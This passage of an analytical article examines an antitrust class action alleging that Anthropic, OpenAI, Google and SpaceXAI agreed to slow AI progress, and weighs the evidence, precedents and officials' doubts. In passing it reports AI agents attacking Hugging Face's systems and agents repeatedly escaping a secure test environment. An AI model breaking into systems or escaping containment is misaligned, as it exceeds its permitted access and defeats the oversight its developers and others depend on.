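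The companies also had an outside reason to talk that summer. In the essay, Amodei writes that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face. The attack happened in July, and the evaluation group METR published its investigation on August 26. Reading about a swarm of agents breaking into another company's systems might well have prompted developers to call each other, but it doesn't explain what they agreed.

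The seniority of the speakers is the most worrying signal, because chief executives can postpone a product and the researchers who ran the 2025 tests probably could not. But chief executives also announce their companies' policies, so it is unsurprising that they were the ones who replied to Amodei. Lehane named only Anthropic and Google as OpenAI's partners in the talks, and the plaintiffs' best-known evidence against SpaceXAI is Musk's post, which included the words "Dario is right". An investigator should therefore not assume that SpaceXAI joined whatever the other three were doing.

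There is no public evidence that launch dates have changed. According to Levine, the plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement has not yet visibly affected products. Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. The escape would have given OpenAI a reason to pause even if it had no rivals, so the pause alone does not show that the alleged slowdown has begun. In November Amodei wrote that "everything is happening faster".

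Amodei's description of the plan also changed. In September, the second step was for frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI. In November, after the lawsuit, he summarised the same step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace. The new wording is closer to what competition law allows. It may just be a short summary, or he may have come to prefer legislation, which the November essay proposes. Either way, an investigator who wants to know what he proposed to his rivals on September 12 should use the text from that day.

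### An agreement made in public

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* bring a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the United States. They say a subscription buys ongoing improvements as well as today's model, so if rivals agree to slow the improvements, customers pay the same price for less. Levine reports that the complaint calls this a quality-adjusted overcharge.

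Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and competition would have brought an upgrade in March worth another $5 a month to them. If an agreement delays the upgrade until June, the subscriber loses $15, which the court would triple to $45. An economist would struggle to value the upgrade and would also have to show that it would have arrived in March. That proof requires the company's earlier launch plans, which the plaintiffs don't yet have.

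The complaint is unusual because the plaintiffs allege that the companies made their agreement openly. According to Stan, they write that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" what they were doing. Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in the filing. Every factual source is a press report or a named executive's public statement. The plaintiffs also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

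That is why *Buist* is not a pretext case in the strict sense. The plaintiffs take at face value the companies' stated wish for AI to progress more slowly, and argue that an agreement to slow it is illegal whatever the reason. Their theory would hold even if every executive proved at trial that they sincerely feared AI. They would rely on *Professional Engineers*, under which a sincere fear of competition is no defence.

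Huamani reported that their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the press that AI safety should not depend on "private self-serving agreements". This came closer to an accusation of pretext, but it was a statement to reporters, not an allegation in the case.

Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver, and Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan reports that the plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

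This is weak evidence, because careful companies ask whether something is legal before they do it. A request for permission to hold certain conversations also suggests that at least some of those conversations had not yet happened. Altman may also have meant only that OpenAI could let in outside evaluators, which needs no agreement with a rival.

The plaintiffs could still argue pretext based on the private meetings. They allege that company representatives have met regularly in a working group since July. If discovery produced notes in which members compared launch dates under the heading "safety standards", the plaintiffs would have evidence of a hidden purpose as well as a public one. Notes about evaluators' access and the reporting of dangerous incidents would help the companies.

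### Whether public statements can prove an agreement

Rivals can make an unlawful agreement in public, but it is hard to tell a promise from an opinion that several people happen to share. In his essay, Amodei does not say how much developers should slow down. He says that pacing would not mean halting training, and suggests that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman committed to the same step. Musk endorsed the proposal, and Hassabis called it the right path forward and connected it to a standards body he had suggested in July. None of these replies gave a date, a limit on the pace of development or a way to detect whether a company had broken its promise.

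A lawsuit over airline baggage fees shows the limits of public statements as evidence of collusion. In October 2008 the chief executive of AirTran told investors that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but did not want to do so before Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta. About two weeks later Delta announced a $15 fee, and AirTran soon did the same. Passengers sued both airlines for collusion. A federal court in Atlanta let the case go forward in 2010 but ruled for the airlines without a trial in 2017, and an appeals court agreed the following year. Delta had its own commercial reasons to introduce the fee.

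The subscribers' case is stronger than the passengers' in some ways. AirTran's chief executive never proposed coordination, whereas Amodei used the word. A selfish reason for one AI company to slow down alone is also harder to find, as acknowledged in the July statement about competitive pressure. But unlike the passengers, who could point to two new fees, the subscribers can't yet point to a delayed model. A judge who applied *Twombly* might conclude that four people had only expressed support for an idea.

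### The companies' answers and the state of the case

The companies did not immediately respond when Huamani asked them about the lawsuit. According to Levine, as of October 3 all four had received the complaint but none had answered it in court. OpenAI's response was due on October 14, and responses from Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI were due on October 15. The first case conference is on December 23, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins in the Northern District of California. The court has not approved a class of subscribers and does not appear to have ruled on the complaint by early December.

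The closest thing to a public defence came before the lawsuit began, when OpenAI's Lehane told reporters that the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Deccan Chronicle. That is true of much safety work, such as comparing attacks on models already on sale, but doubtful for an agreement about how fast to improve those models. His reported remarks don't show which kind of coordination he meant.

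The companies could also rely on a rule that protects lobbying. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that rivals may jointly ask the government for a law even if they intend it to hurt competitors. The July statement's request for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development would probably qualify. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. But the rule protects only the request, not an agreement that rivals carry out while they wait for a reply. Under *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), judges may also admit lobbying as evidence of purpose in some circumstances.

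The companies can also argue that the claim for damages is premature, because US law awards damages to customers who have already lost something, and the plaintiffs accept that the effect on products has not appeared. The plaintiffs' request for an injunction is easier to defend, because a court can act to prevent a threatened loss. The plaintiffs say the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models. That may be true, but investment plans are internal documents, which the plaintiffs cannot demand until their case survives a motion to dismiss.

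### Officials' suspicions about motive

Several officials have questioned why the companies want permission to coordinate. On September 15, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He reasoned that regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

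The administration made a similar accusation in its "moat-digging" remark, which Law360 put in a headline. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. President Donald Trump has also questioned the companies' motives, but he asked why they would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as Huamani reported. The same rules can hardly protect the companies and ruin them, so these officials seem to share a suspicion of the companies' motives but disagree about what the rules would do.

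Critics outside government have pointed to Anthropic's position in the market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the AI race when Amodei wrote his essay, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company might want everyone to slow down while it is ahead, but by slowing down it would also give up the chance to increase its lead. Amodei says Anthropic has sometimes sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Neither argument is enough to establish why he wrote the essay.

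All of these are opinions about motive, and none of the speakers cited a message, a meeting or a changed launch plan. In the terms of the worked investigation, their likelihood ratio is close to 1, because a sceptical official would probably say the same about an honest proposal as about a dishonest one. The opinions do give a company less reason to expect a friendly letter from the agencies, and Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

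Ruberry describes the FTC's inquiry, which covers OpenAI and Anthropic, as an inquiry into risks to consumers that followed reports of AI agents behaving dangerously. Although news of it came two weeks after Ferguson's speech, its existence is not evidence that the FTC suspects an unlawful agreement, because the agency enforces consumer protection law as well as competition law. The inquiry could still produce documents that bear on the companies' cooperation.

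### Cooperation with the government's encouragement

The White House accord of September 29 complicated the picture because leaders of rival companies signed commitments at the government's invitation. Ruberry calls the accord self-regulatory. According to Amodei, it advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators. A company that admits evaluators can still release its models whenever it likes, so competition enforcers should have little concern about that part of the accord.

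The accord can't make an unlawful agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their programme. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not authorised. The same rule would apply if the developers coordinated their release dates and cited the accord as a defence. A White House invitation would still be an innocent explanation for the meeting itself.

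In December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. On December 5 they published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

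The companies' secrecy has a strong innocent explanation, since secrecy about an unrepaired weakness is normal in security work and a government agency had asked for even more caution than the companies announced. Some experts worry about going further. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because discoveries are unlikely to stay inside a few companies or one country.

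For a competition enforcer, the safeguards deserve more attention than the secrecy because they affect what customers can buy. A bank's security engineer, for example, may need a model's help to test the bank's own encryption. If each company chose its own safeguards, an engineer whom Claude refused could try ChatGPT. If the companies agreed on what both models must refuse, the engineer would not have that option, and the companies would have to explain why telling each other about the weaknesses was not enough. The joint statement does not show whether the companies made such an agreement.
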